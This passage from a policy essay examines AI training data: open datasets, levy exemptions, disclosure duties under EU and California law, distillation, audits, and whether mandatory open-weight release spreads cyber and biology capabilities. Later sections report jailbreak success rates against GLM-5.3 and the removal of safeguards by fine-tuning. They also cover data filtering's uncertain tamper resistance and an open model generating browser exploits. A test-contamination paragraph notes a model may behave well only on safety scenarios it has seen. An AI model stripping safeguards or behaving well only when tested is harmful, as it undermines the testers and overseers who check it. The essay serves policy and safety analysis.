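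Open collections did less well in a later comparison. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from different datasets. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 57% across eleven tests, against 50% for the Common Pile's filtered text and 47% for the English part of Common Corpus, another open collection. Both open collections scored below every carefully filtered web dataset at all four model sizes tested. Comma therefore matched Llama 1 partly because the web datasets of 2023 were weak.

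A third collection, *MixtureVitae* (2025), reached 56% by adding a lot of machine-written reasoning and instruction text to permissively licensed sources. Its advantage over the other open collections was largest on two tests that reward practice with exam-style questions. Across the other nine tests, the web-trained model led it 64% to 59%. The Common Pile's developers avoided machine-written text because it is unsettled whether an open licence is valid for text from a model that learned from unlicensed pages.

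Other projects have been smaller. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. TinyComma beat other openly trained models of its size but not the larger Comma models. *The German Commons* (2025) assembled 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, about a third of what the Common Pile kept after filtering. Developers working in smaller languages would have even less, so a rule that pushed them towards open text would hurt them more than it would hurt developers working in English.

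Old books alone produce much weaker models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. It did about as well as an identical web-trained model on basic language and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The only programs it wrote correctly were one-liners and small changes to the examples it was given. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pre-1931 model answered 55.8% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and 77.4% for a small Qwen3 model. The paper's own model, trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1914, scored 43.3%.

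Some of this weakness comes from bad scans. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A national library that published accurate transcriptions would therefore help newcomers without charging anyone, and large companies would gain less because they already have so much other text.

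Respecting opt-outs reduces model performance much less than training only on open text does. Fan and colleagues trained one model on all of FineWeb-Edu and another without the sites that blocked AI crawlers. The first averaged 42.5% on general tests and the second 42.8%, which is no measurable difference. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6%, probably because other sites republish the same facts. Performance dropped noticeably in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best material. The models were small and the study used opt-outs from January 2025, so the loss could grow as more sites object.

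Apertus uses this looser standard at full scale. Xu and colleagues report that the larger Apertus 1.5 model, before post-training, averaged 58.3% on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. Qwen3.5, with less than half as many parameters, averaged 82.8%. Olmo 3, whose developers didn't sort web pages by licence, averaged 67.5%. Data rules can't explain most of Qwen's lead, since Olmo 3 also trails Qwen by 15 points. Computing power, training methods and data that Alibaba hasn't published probably matter more.

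A newcomer can also adapt an open-weight model such as Qwen3.5 instead of collecting trillions of tokens, but it then depends on a larger company continuing to release models. A data charge would therefore do the most harm to developers that want to train their own models from scratch, and whoever designs the charge has to decide which of them to exempt.

### Exempting research, small firms and open models

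The usual remedy is to exempt research, small firms and open models. Each exemption can also help a large company avoid paying.

The Society of Audiovisual Authors warns about "data laundering", in which a research body builds a dataset under the research exception and a company then trains a commercial model on it. The Hamburg court that first heard the LAION case granted LAION the research exception regardless of what companies did with its dataset. The society thinks a company that acquires such a dataset should have to license the protected works in it or delete them, unless the owners have had a way to opt out. That rule would be reasonable for a scheme based on licences, but a charge on commercial revenue avoids the problem because the company owes it wherever the dataset came from.

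For small firms, an allowance works better than a threshold. If a 1.5% charge applies to all revenue once a firm earns more than €10 million, earning one more euro costs it €150,000. If the first €10 million is free for everyone, that extra euro costs 1.5 cents. The law should also count the revenue of parent companies, or a large company could reduce its charge by putting each product in its own subsidiary. If a large company buys an exempt start-up, it should owe the charge on what the start-up's model earns from then on.

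Exempting organisations by legal form could exempt some of the largest AI companies. Vincent suggests giving certain organisations clear permission to train on Common Crawl and asks whether these should be nonprofits, universities or public benefit corporations. Public benefit corporations are for-profit companies whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, so including this category would exempt two of the companies that most need to pay.

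Open models are the hardest case. Suppose a social media company publishes a model's weights for free and uses the same model to run an assistant that brings in more advertising. A start-up earns €20 million selling access to a closed model. Under a law that exempted all open models, the start-up would pay €300,000 and the social media company would pay nothing, even as the start-up lost customers to the free model.

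The exemption should therefore cover publishing a model but not running a commercial service on it, which is roughly how Open Future's levy would work. The social media company would then owe a charge on its assistant, as long as the law also counts free services.

Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models but earns most of its money from chips, so it would pay little under this rule. That seems acceptable, because cloud companies that sell access to Nemotron would pay. A law could also limit the exemption to developers that publish their training data and code. The exemption would then cover Apertus and Olmo 3 but not Qwen. This limit would reward the openness that outsiders need to check a model, but it could also discourage companies from publishing weights that newcomers rely on.

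### Fewer developers and safety

A regulator can supervise five developers more closely than fifty. It could place inspectors in each company, and an agreement to pause a dangerous kind of training would need only five signatures. Companies with fewer rivals may also feel less pressure to release a model before they finish testing it.

Data charges are a poor way to get fewer or better-supervised frontier developers, because they would mostly remove developers that are not at the frontier. A company that can spend billions on computing can also afford the licences, so the number of developers building the most capable models would hardly change. The charges would fall hardest on start-ups, universities and public projects, whose models are usually less capable and so less dangerous. A government can instead write rules that apply only above a certain level of computing power or capability.

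Losing the smaller developers would also reduce outside scrutiny. Researchers can trace the behaviour of Olmo 3 or Apertus back to its training data, which they can't do with ChatGPT or Claude, because the developers publish their sources and copies of the model from different stages of training. If licence fees ended projects like Olmo and Apertus, researchers would have fewer models to study this way, and regulators would depend more on what the largest companies chose to tell them.

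Those companies would also be harder to discipline. If every hospital and tax office in a country ran on models from two suppliers, its government would hesitate to ban either of them, even after a serious safety failure. A threat to close the market, one of the few ways to make a foreign developer accept any condition, would be much less believable.

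## Would conditions make developers more secretive?

A developer that pays for each work it lists has a reason to list fewer. If it pays a share of its revenue instead, listing every work doesn't raise the charge, although authors could still use the list to sue.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a law requires developers to publish their data sources. A developer that complies may face fees and claims from owners who find their works on the list, and its rivals may learn something useful. A developer that stays vague risks a fine, and some owners may prove that it used their works anyway. If it cares only about money, it will publish a full list when

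C + A < q × F + c

- C is what owners can expect to collect once the list is public.
- A is the value of the advantage that the developer loses to rivals.
- q is the chance that a regulator penalises silence, and F is the size of the penalty.
- c is what owners can expect to collect without the list.

A hypothetical company has €10 billion of worldwide revenue, €2 billion of it in the EU. The AI Act's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million, so if the company sees a 40% chance of paying it, the expected fine is €120 million. Under a licence that charges for listed works, a full list would cost the company €250 million. Without the list, owners have a 10% chance of proving the same use and collecting the same amount, which makes the expected cost €25 million. Alternatively, a levy takes 1.5% of the company's EU revenue, or €30 million, and the law protects it from claims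 over training. The probabilities and the licence fee are invented.

| Expected cost | Licence, full list | Licence, vague list | Levy, full list | Levy, vague list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fees, claims or levy | €250 million | €25 million | €30 million | €30 million |
| Lost advantage | €20 million | €0 | €20 million | €0 |
| Fine for silence | €0 | €120 million | €0 | €120 million |
| Total | €270 million | €145 million | €50 million | €150 million |

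The company saves €125 million by staying vague under the licence, but €100 million by publishing under the levy. For fines alone to make publishing cheaper under the licence, the regulator would have to convince the company that it had more than an 82% chance of paying the maximum fine.

The levy result depends on developers being protected from claims, and a European law can't protect them in American courts. American lawyers can read a list published under EU rules. If it showed that a company had pirated 100,000 books with registered copyrights, US statutory damages could run from $75 million to $15 billion. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU's disclosure rules may inadvertently create this kind of legal exposure.

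A levy also gives the company no reason to publish, so in this example the fine is its only incentive. Vincent's presumed-use tax would add another, since companies that document their data could pay less.

### What companies have published in Europe

The AI Act's duty to publish a training summary took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. They fill in a six-page form with sections on public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data.

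The form leaves providers some discretion. Large providers name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the volume of content scraped. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, small providers name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a provider got a private dataset from a third party, without a commercial licence from the rightsholders, it has to name the dataset only if its use is publicly known. Otherwise it can give a general description.

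In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries up to 12 January 2026 and found five. They assessed each on 242 measures of transparency and usefulness. Four passed, including Apertus, and Microsoft's Phi failed.

Enforcement changed the numbers quickly. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries. Its running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80, along with 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't. Developers therefore respond to the threat of a fine, as the comparison above predicts. But most large companies have published documents with mediocre grades:

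| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss universities) | B+ | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney's image and video models | D | D+ |

The grades reflect the Lab's reading of the law, and the Commission might be more lenient. The omissions are easier to judge. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they had used, so a publisher couldn't check whether its pages were included. Some companies wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, without saying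 whether they did.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know more about a company's data than outsiders could find out. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted those that had published no summary.

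A missing EU summary doesn't always mean a company is secretive. The Lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models, yet IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the organisers had also changed the questions and added companies. Companies were least open about training data and computing power.

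### California's weaker law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers' dataset summaries to cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that the transparency law doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcement. The state would probably have to use its unfair competition law, which sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, so a thousand violations would cost a company at most $2.5 million. A private plaintiff would have to show that the missing disclosure caused a financial loss, and could not collect those penalties. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally break the transparency law to avoid much larger liability under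 copyright or privacy law.

The major companies did post descriptions of their training data, but a novelist could not tell from any of them whether the developer had used her book. OpenAI briefly described broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that some datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic's description was the most detailed.

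Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak and destroys its trade secrets without compensation. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports that the company considers its datasets valuable "precisely because they are not public".

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. According to PPC Land (2026), he found xAI's claims too general because it had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on free speech. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. California's lawyers argue that the summaries are factual product information and that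 xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to reveal.

### Lawsuits or rivalry?

A promise of confidentiality might persuade companies to disclose if they are staying silent to protect trade secrets. If they fear lawsuits, it helps only if owners can't get the information through the courts.

Some of the secrecy about training data began before most of the copyright suits against developers of language models. OpenAI published GPT-3's main data sources in 2020, along with the share each contributed to training. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld such details, citing competition and safety.

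Meta's experience is better evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure. In February 2023 it named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the sources of its first Llama model. Authors cited this when they sued Meta in July. Later that month Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The release came too soon after the suit to show that the suit caused the change, but other developers could see that Meta's disclosure had been used against it in a lawsuit.

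Image generators show a similar pattern. Bria, which trains on licensed pictures, gets some of the best grades on the Lab's list, while Midjourney, which Disney and Universal are suing, gets some of the worst. A company with permission for its data has little to fear from listing it. But Adobe, which also relies largely on licensed pictures, gets only a C+ for transparency.

In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that rivalry can't explain much of developers' secrecy. They think all the large developers pre-train on nearly the same public web, so complete summaries would show almost identical lists of websites. They also suspect that each company is waiting for another to publish the first full summary.

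This argument is convincing for lists of websites and books. It is weaker for how much of each source a developer uses, how it filters them, and which examples it commissions from experts for post-training, because rivals could copy those choices. Developers probably keep quiet about where their data came from mostly because they fear lawsuits, but competition is a bigger reason for their silence about what they do with it. A law could therefore require developers to publish their sources and let them keep those choices confidential.

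### How synthetic text hides its sources

A developer can have a model write twenty questions and answers about the facts in a newspaper article, then train on those instead of the article. Many developers do this because it improves their models. Olmo 3's developers openly recorded the questions they had made from Reddit posts. A less open developer could delete the articles and describe the questions and answers as synthetic data.

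When a developer rewrites an article as questions, the obligations attached to the article rarely carry over. Copyright protects wording, and the new questions may not contain any of the article's sentences. The developer copied the article to rewrite it and may have needed a licence for that copy, but someone inspecting only the final training set would find no trace of it. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector searching for matching strings of words would miss paraphrases and translations. The EU form has a section on synthetic data, but the Lab finds many of the answers unclear.

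Distillation adds a second developer. Suppose one developer trains a model on unlicensed novels, and another trains its own model on a million of that model's answers. The second developer has never copied a novel, and it can't list the novels because the first developer hasn't published its sources. The first developer owes the novelists nothing for the second model, which it doesn't sell. Its terms of use may forbid distillation, but they give novelists no rights.

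On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

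The Chinese side has a point about consistency. American developers object when others learn from their text, although they learned from other people's published text without asking. But a customer who accepts terms of use has at least made a promise, and most people whose pages crawlers copy never asked for one.

Disclosure rules could make distillation riskier, because a company that broke a rival's terms by distilling its model would have to admit it in its summary. The rules would also give the company another reason to be vague. DeepSeek's summary gets a D+ on both measures, and the Lab's list has no summaries from Alibaba or Moonshot. A levy on sales would apply to a distilled model at the same rate as any other.

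### What outsiders can't check

Secrecy about data also makes models harder to assess for safety. In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through links in a LAION dataset. He could do so because LAION had published the links. LAION then withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version. Nobody outside Midjourney can run the same search on its training data. The Lab notes that xAI's summary for Grok doesn't mention removing such images, even though the form has a section on illegal content.

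Testers also have a harder time assessing a model's dangerous knowledge without the training data. If a model won't explain how to make a virus spread more easily, it may never have been trained on the relevant papers, or it may have been trained on them and then trained to refuse. Getting past the refusals would be dangerous only in the second case. A tester who could search the training data would know which topics to probe.

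Test scores can also mislead when questions have leaked into a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer half of a 200-question test without having seen the questions. If it has memorised the answers to 40 of them, it gets those 40 right and half of the other 160, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. Safety tests can have the same problem, because a model may behave well only on scenarios it has seen. In early 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check.

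People who want to know whether a developer used their personal data are in a similar position. They can ask a chatbot about themselves, but a model may have learned from a document without ever repeating it. Shen and colleagues argue that these people would need a search service that tells them, yes or no, whether a given document was in the training data, and that no current policy requires one. Such a service is technically feasible, since the Allen Institute for AI already lets users look for exact matches between its models' answers and their training text.

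### Presuming that undisclosed works were used

An author who sues a developer normally has to prove that it used her work. The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly, but the Law Society of Ireland notes that the office won't check for particular works, so the burden of proof stays with her.

The European Parliament wants to reverse this burden when a provider hasn't fully met its transparency duties. A court would presume that the provider had used the work unless the provider proved otherwise. Under the legal affairs committee's text, a provider that lost would also pay the author's reasonable legal costs. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026), from a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, proposed a similar presumption for the Council's member countries. The Council is a human rights organisation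 separate from the EU.

In the example, suppose the presumption raised the owners' chance of proving use from 10% to 90%. Their expected claims against a company that stayed vague would rise from €25 million to €225 million. Staying vague would cost the company €345 million in total, against €270 million for publishing a full list, so it would publish the list.

The presumption establishes that a work was used, which isn't always infringement. A provider could still rely on the EU's mining exception for works whose owners never opted out. The presumption would therefore help newspapers much more than bloggers, and it would do nothing for people worried about their personal data.

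If any gap in the paperwork could trigger the presumption, a small developer that misread the form could face claims from authors across Europe. A developer that already publishes its data could easily rebut those claims, but one that holds licensed archives in confidence could not do so publicly. I think the presumption should apply only to serious omissions that a developer fails to correct after a warning.

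The committee text would also require an itemised list of every copyrighted work. Olmo 3's filtered crawl had 9.7 billion documents. At 100 characters each, their web addresses alone would fill about a terabyte. A search service would be more useful to authors than a list of that size.

### Confidential audits and protection for those who disclose

For safety, a confidential audit works better than a public list, partly because publishing hazardous data would be dangerous. Before training, the developer would give the regulator a digital fingerprint of its dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Auditors could later search the dataset in a secure room for test questions, dangerous material and personal details. They would also need training records to confirm that the developer had trained on this dataset and no other, and confirming this is as hard here as it was for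 a public data trust. Controlled inspection has some precedent, since an American court has let authors suing OpenAI examine its training data.

An audit needs an auditor with time and money. Shen and colleagues give the discouraging example of American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels this way, and it won only two court orders over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

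Companies will also resist an audit if authors' lawyers can get its findings. A government could bar the use of safety audits in copyright cases, but authors would then learn nothing from them. It is therefore easier to handle safety checks and copyright claims separately.

The remaining option is to make honest disclosure cheaper. A law could cap what owners can claim for past training on sources that a developer has listed, while keeping the developer fully liable for any it omitted. If the cap were €50 million, a full list would cost the company in the example €70 million, compared with €145 million for a vague one. Competition authorities offer a similar bargain when they reduce or cancel fines for the first member of a cartel to report it.

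Many authors would see this as an amnesty, and the Parliament's committee insists that new licences must not count as redress for past unauthorised use. A cap that covered pirated copies would be especially hard to defend, because it would leave developers that had bought their books worse off than those that hadn't. The exchange looks better for ordinary web pages, since most of their owners could never have proved their claims. An American developer would still want the same protection from Congress before publishing a list that American lawyers could use against it.

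## Would mandatory release spread dangerous capabilities?

A law that made developers publish their newest models at launch would give everyone, including criminals, some dangerous abilities months earlier than they get them now. A law that let developers wait a year would add much less risk, because open-weight models tend to match the best closed models within about seven months. But they catch up more slowly in some abilities than in others, and the abilities that take longest may be the most dangerous.

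### Weights, datasets and documentation

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private machines that nobody monitors.

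Some open-weight models have weak safeguards to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but government testers found a similar problem with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks.

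A published dataset can't be withdrawn, but most training data is text that people can already find online. The danger comes from small collections that bring scattered hazardous material together. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who test safeguards use one such collection of biology documents, which its owners share only with people who register. The worst text to publish would be what a developer removed as hazardous, since an attacker could train the model on exactly what it lacks. A release law should therefore cover the data used to train a model but exempt the data the developer removed.

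Documentation carries the least risk, because a list of sources doesn't give anyone a working model. It could still help an attacker if it named the hazardous documents the developer had excluded, so developers should describe those only by category.

### How far open models trail in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares models using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to when its weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag grows until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

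Open models lag further behind in hacking. AISI's July study put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's own index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports results on three newer ranges with stronger defences. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while freely available models have become better at hacking.

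| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |
| Short hacking tasks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks (July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated attacks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

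These ranges are still easier than real targets. The range AISI used in July had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of the newer ranges.

Open models can already do real damage, though. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the period between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. The open model GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from Mozilla's published fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

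There is less evidence about biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It estimates that open models generally lag by four to eight months. AISI warns that its hacking results can't be applied to other abilities, so a legislature would need separate measurements for biology before relying on any particular lag.

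### Is the delay shorter than the lag?

Suppose a closed model launches and open-weight models match it five months later. If the law makes its developer publish the weights at launch, everyone gets the model's abilities five months early. A three-month delay reduces that to two months, and after a delay of five months or more, the release adds no ability that people couldn't already download. In general, the number of months gained is the time open-weight models take to catch up minus the required delay, or zero if the delay is longer.

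In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, the developer needed eight months of exclusive sales to break even, and about a year once it had to cover failed projects too. Both periods are longer than every lag in the table. A release duty that leaves developers enough time to recover their costs would therefore probably add little to the spread of dangerous abilities or to what the public can do with AI. Its main benefit would be that outsiders could study the models that millions of people had used.

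The test depends on other developers continuing to publish strong models, and the leading ones are Chinese companies that a European or American release law might not govern. If those Chinese companies had published nothing, the lag on Raschka's general index on 3 December would have been at least 177 days instead of 93. A law that fixed the delay at four months because the lag was three could therefore become dangerous if the lag grew.

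A general score can also hide a large gap in one ability. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Raschka's index put it 95 days behind. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the target's computer. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. A regulator looking only at general scores would have badly underestimated how much hacking ability publishing those American models would add. The lag may also depend on distillation, which The Decoder suggests as a reason for K3's weakness in hacking. Stricter rules against distillation could therefore lengthen the lag.

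Open models' past lags are a poor guide after a sudden jump in capability. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured. In July, AISI couldn't tell whether open models would match them. Kimi K3.1 Pro had nearly done so by November, but open developers might take two years to copy the next jump. That jump might also come in an unreleased model, because developers may hold stronger models than they sell. The test would still work if the delay started when a model went on sale, but not if the law also covered models that a company had only used internally.

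Releasing a model before open models catch up could also shorten the time they take to match its successor. Other developers could build on the published model instead of spending months reaching the same level.

A law could deal with most of these problems by replacing a fixed release date with a test. Developers would have to release a model once independent testers found that existing open-weight models matched it on each dangerous ability. The law would still need a minimum delay to protect investment.

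### Removing hazardous material before training

Developers could instead make models safer to publish by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. Safeguards added after training are easy to undo, often with no more than a few hundred steps of further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and that it is hard to remove afterwards.

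O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They compiled key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In another, a small language model reviewed some of them and kept the harmless ones. The review took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filters.

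The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject but showed no measurable loss in other abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, they substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much training as models could resist with the best safeguards added after their initial training.

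This is encouraging, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models were originally trained on, so a well-funded attacker who had the right documents could afford to continue. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. The models were also weak, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one answered half of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

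Later research has mixed implications. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Filtering made the models, which had 35 million to 3 billion parameters, worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used filtered data, but regularly added training steps that taught the model not to predict medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. A developer using this method would have to keep and guard a collection of the hazardous text.

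But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing knowledge caused the resistance in the 2025 experiments. It reports that an unfiltered model can easily gain similar resistance through a change in how its weights are represented, and concludes that filtering may offer little or no lasting protection. Researchers have measured resistance only to the attacks they tried, and a real attacker would look for the fastest one. Filtering still looks worth doing because it takes few resources, but a government shouldn't treat a model as safe to publish just because it was filtered.

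### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided a rare commercial test in October 2026. It had found that its model's hacking ability rose steadily during later training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

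Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on and three attempts allowed at each. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved 33.3%. The removals cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker who wanted a stronger model could also have used DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

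In AISI's December result, the published model still matched Anthropic's June model on the three ranges, so it had kept much of its ability. Removing data probably works less well for hacking than for biology because much of hacking is skilled programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. A virus protocol depends more on particular facts. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

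### What openness gives in return

AISI says open weights let organisations run a model without sending private data to its developer, adapt it to a specific job, and rely on it without worrying that a company will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. Open weights also leave fewer people dependent on a handful of suppliers, which matters if data charges or computing costs are already reducing the number of competitors.

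Outside scrutiny is at least as strong a reason to publish a model's data recipe as to publish its weights, which don't reveal what the model learned from. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A law that required every developer to publish detailed documentation, but not weights, would help outside researchers considerably and give attackers almost nothing.

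Openness can also help defenders. Moonshot argues that security teams need capable open models to check old code that is rarely reviewed, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit from GLM-5.3. But a sudden release probably favours attackers in the early months, even if defenders gain more in the long run, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a hospital has to install every fix on every machine.

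Sceptics of the danger argue, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model whose developer could monitor its customers, so its launch is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download it. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* at the end of October, after a rush of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". He thinks the cyber risks of AI have started to materialise, though he also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working.

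### Thresholds, deposits and vetted researchers

A release law could exempt models above a certain level of dangerous ability. Moonshot's rule is relative. It doesn't want open releases to exceed the hacking ability of existing models, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The weakness of such a rule is that the limit keeps moving. Moonshot's models went from 33.3% to 81% on its test in about three months. An absolute threshold would exempt any model that could, say, break into a well-defended network, even if many closed models could do the same.

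An absolute threshold suits a mandate better. A company that releases models voluntarily can withhold one if its own tests raise concerns, but under a mandate it would need a legal exemption. The exemption would achieve little once an equally capable open model existed, so it could end at that point.

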